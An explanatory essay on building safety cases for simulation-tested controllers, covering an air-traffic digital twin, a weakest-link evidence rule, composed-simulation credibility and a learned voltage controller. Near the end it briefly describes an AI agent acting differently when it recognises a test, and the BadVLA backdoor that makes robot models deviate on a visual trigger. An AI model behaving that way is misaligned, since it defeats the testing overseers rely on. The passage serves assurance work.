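The twin clearly beats BADA, but that does not show that it is accurate enough. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. If an error of 566 feet per minute persisted for two minutes, the aircraft would be 1,132 feet from its predicted height. The comparison may also understate the twin's error on new flights, because the training data may include flights from the test week. That week began on 1 July 2019, and Keane and colleagues give July to September 2019 as the period of the training data.

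Pepper and colleagues tested the spread of possible flight paths by comparing how long real and simulated descents took. The share of descents completed by a given time differs by at most 15.8 percentage points between the two. On average, the simulated times would have to shift by 31.8 seconds to match the real distribution. They describe the visual agreement as good, but there is no threshold for judging whether these figures are acceptable, and they suggest that regulators could set one.

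The second result comes from a training course for human controllers. Trainees had completed each of its 31 exercises 32 times on the college's own simulator. The researchers issued the same instructions in the twin and measured how far each aircraft was from its position in the original run. In every exercise, the average error was well below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally, the limits the college's instructors had suggested.

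This is good evidence that the twin reproduces the course, but it compares two simulators, so it is not evidence about real aircraft. The averages could also hide a serious error. In an exercise with 20 aircraft, one that was 20 miles out of place throughout would add only 1 mile to the average.

Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin. Their case sets out the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet. They also question their assumption that engineers can assess the twin separately from the agents. Their doubt is justified because the recorded flights followed human controllers' instructions. An agent trained in the twin might direct traffic in ways humans rarely do, and nobody has measured the twin's accuracy in those situations.

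### The weakest necessary evidence

Even with all its evidence in place, a safety case needs a way to combine strong results with weak ones. Singh and colleagues propose a simple rule. They grade evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong on up to 15 dimensions, such as timing, network realism and transfer from simulation to reality. The grade for a deployment claim $D$ can then be no higher than

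$$\mathcal L(D)=\min_{d\in\mathrm{Rel}(D)}e(d)$$

where $e(d)$ is the grade on dimension $d$, and $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$ contains the dimensions whose failure would, on its own, invalidate the argument for $D$.

The industrial-control example uses SWaT, a physical water-treatment testbed with real controllers and instruments. Suppose a program detects cyberattacks on this testbed, and its developers claim that it would protect a different water plant. The testbed provides strong evidence on such things as network realism and the recording of what happened. But the other plant may have different equipment and give attackers different ways in, so the evidence is weak on whether the attacks are realistic for that plant and whether the results would transfer to it. The claim therefore remains weak, however many attacks the developers run on the testbed.

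The developers could instead claim only that the program detected the recorded attacks on SWaT. This claim does not depend on transfer, so the grade can rise if the recordings and labels are good. Singh and colleagues assign these grades to illustrate the rule and report no new experiment.

NASA advises against combining grades for different kinds of evidence, because its factors are largely independent. Singh and colleagues allow strong evidence of one kind to compensate for weak evidence of another in some cases, but only through a change in the argument. For example, an independent safety interlock could make evidence about a robot's vision unnecessary, provided that the interlock does not use the same cameras. The argument would then need evidence about the interlock's sensors, speed and ability to stop the robot.

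If thousands of hours of field operation establish that commands arrive on time, nobody needs to show that the simulator reproduces network delays. When two complete arguments support the same claim and share no assumptions, it would be reasonable to grade each by its weakest evidence and use the better grade. Averaging the grades within an argument would be wrong, because excellent network data cannot make up for a missing protection function.

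The rule deals less well with safety margins. A simulator error of 1 volt is harmless if the simulated voltage stays 2.5 volts inside the limit, but not if it stays only 0.5 volts inside. A grade of "moderate" for physics does not distinguish these cases unless the engineers consider the margin when they assign the grade.

The rule is also too generous in one respect. Suppose a case needs five smaller claims to be true, and each has a 95% chance. The chance that all five are true is 77% if they are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they are not. The rule takes the minimum, so it still gives 95%. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that strong grades on every dimension do not prove that the evidence is sufficient, and that the result is not a probability of safety.

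The rule is therefore most useful for deciding what evidence to collect next. It also depends on a complete list of necessary dimensions. Singh and colleagues want engineers to derive that list from the hazards and the applicable standards, and do not allow them to drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. But engineers who did not know about the limit on repeated voltage dips would not have listed evidence about it.

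### When credible parts do not make a credible whole

Most large simulations combine models from several teams or suppliers. Barbedienne and colleagues argue that checking each model separately does not show that the combined simulation is credible. None of the five frameworks they compare has a systematic method for establishing the credibility of the combined simulation.

Errors that are acceptable in individual models can add up in the complete simulation. Suppose engineers accept a transformer model, a line model and a load model because each is accurate to within 1 volt. If their errors are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 volts in the same direction, the complete simulation is wrong by 2.5 volts. The connections between models can also introduce errors, for example when co-simulated models exchange values too rarely.

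The direct solution is to compare the whole simulation with measurements, but these may not exist early in a project, and suppliers may be unable to share theirs. Barbedienne and colleagues therefore suggest estimating how much each model affects the output that the decision depends on. Engineers could then focus on validating the most influential models.

Local sensitivity analysis changes each parameter slightly and records the effect. It takes little computation but can fail badly for protection settings. Suppose voltage dips to 80% of normal in a simulation where the inverters disconnect below 70%. Raising that threshold to 71% changes nothing, so the setting appears to have no influence. But if the real threshold is 85%, the same dip disconnects every inverter.

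Methods that explore each parameter's whole range are more likely to reveal this, but they need more runs. For 50 parameters, the local method needs as few as 51 runs. The Morris method, which repeats the changes from many random starting points, needs 1,020 runs if it uses 20 of them. Both methods measure the influence of parameters, not of whole models. Barbedienne and colleagues suggest replacing one model at a time with a simplified version to see how much the result changes, but this is not yet an established method.

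Showing that the whole simulation matches the real system is not enough either, because errors in different parts can cancel out. For example, two teams replayed the 1996 blackout in western North America in simulation and matched the recordings with different explanations. A safety case therefore needs evidence about both the parts and the whole.

### A safety case for a learned voltage controller

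Suppose a utility wants to use a learned controller to switch capacitor banks and operate a battery on one distribution feeder. It wants to claim that the ten-minute average voltage at every customer's connection leaves the 110–127 volt band on fewer than one day in 1,000. The claim applies to one software version, the present equipment, and loads and solar output within the range the utility has metered.

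Field trials alone would need about 3,000 days without a violation, or just over eight years. The utility therefore simulates 10,000 days not used in training. Voltage stays between 112.5 and 124.5 volts on all of them, which leaves a margin of 2.5 volts on each side. At 95% confidence, voltage would go outside this narrower range on at most 0.03% of simulated days.

The real voltage can then leave the wider band only if the simulated voltage leaves the narrower one or the simulator is wrong by more than 2.5 volts. Suppose the utility compares the simulator with meters on 365 days and never finds an error that large. If the days are independent and representative, such errors could still occur on up to 0.8% of days. Together, the two bounds give at least 90% confidence that violations occur on no more than about 0.85% of days. That is about three days a year, more than eight times the intended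 limit.

The statistics therefore support only a much weaker claim. To justify the original one, the utility needs reasons to believe that it has found and controlled the causes of large errors:

| Sub-claim | Supporting evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Physics:** simulated voltage is within 2.5 volts of the real value | Meter data from the ends of the feeder, and measured responses to test commands | Large errors when the battery is nearly empty, a state the old controller avoided |
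| **Settings:** the model contains the settings of every device that can switch or disconnect | Settings read directly from the equipment | Rooftop inverters that disconnect during a dip the simulated ones survive |
| **Timing:** the controller works safely with delays of up to 5 seconds | A hardware-in-the-loop test of the real control device, and delay records from the utility's network | A 20-second delay after a radio link fails |
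| **Coverage:** the simulated days represent all conditions in the stated context | A list of hazards, and a count of simulated days outside the validation domain | Maintenance work that connects a neighbouring feeder's customers to this one |
| **Drift:** the other sub-claims remain true while the controller operates | Regular comparisons with meters, a register of equipment changes, and a tested fallback | New solar panels or firmware that nobody enters in the model |

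To check the simulated physics, the utility also needs data on combinations of battery and capacitor settings that the old controller never used. It can apply some of these under supervision and compare the measured voltages with the simulated ones. Replaying recorded disturbances would test the complete model.

The timing test should run the whole sequence, from a real voltage reading to the response of the capacitor switch. Separate tests of the meter, the network and the controller could all pass even if their combined delay exceeded 5 seconds. If delays in the field can last longer than that, the utility has to show that the controller stops issuing commands and leaves the equipment in a safe state.

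To establish coverage, the utility must compare the list of hazards with the simulated days. Ten thousand days of ordinary weather might include none on which a capacitor bank fails during a heat wave, so the utility would have to simulate such days separately. If it has no measurements for those conditions, it should report the results with the kind of warning NASA requires.

To detect drift, the runtime monitor has to use readings that could contradict the model. Data-cleaning programs sometimes discard implausible values, which may be the first sign that the model is wrong. *SEAL-DT* (Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for digital twins that keeps physical events, sensor readings and the values the twin accepts in separate records. Its tests use synthetic data and concern security, but this separation would also let the utility check whether its twin had rejected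 accurate readings.

The case also assumes that the controller behaves the same way in testing and in service. A small network that converts voltages into switch positions cannot recognise a test, but it may still respond to features found only in simulation, such as readings without noise. An AI agent built on a large general-purpose model might recognise a test from its content and act differently, so good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in service. Singh and colleagues discuss a related problem, BadVLA, an attack on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In simulation, the altered model still performs ordinary tasks well, but its movements deviate when a particular object or visual pattern appears. Separate tests are needed to establish whether such triggers work on physical robots. For the voltage controller, engineers could replay field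 recordings through its normal connections and compare its commands with those it gives for equivalent simulated data.

Suppose the evidence for physics, timing, coverage and drift is strong, but the utility cannot read the settings of 400 rooftop inverters. If a nearby short circuit could make the inverters disconnect, the whole claim is weak under the weakest-link rule. Simulating another million days with the same assumed settings would not strengthen the claim.

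The utility could instead simulate each short circuit with none, some and all of these inverters disconnecting. If voltage stays between 110 and 127 volts in every case, with enough margin for the simulator's error, the claim no longer depends on the inverters' exact disconnection settings. If losing all of them would lower voltage to 108 volts, the utility could keep enough charge in the battery to replace their output. It would then have to show that the battery responds in time and that the learned controller cannot use the reserved charge.
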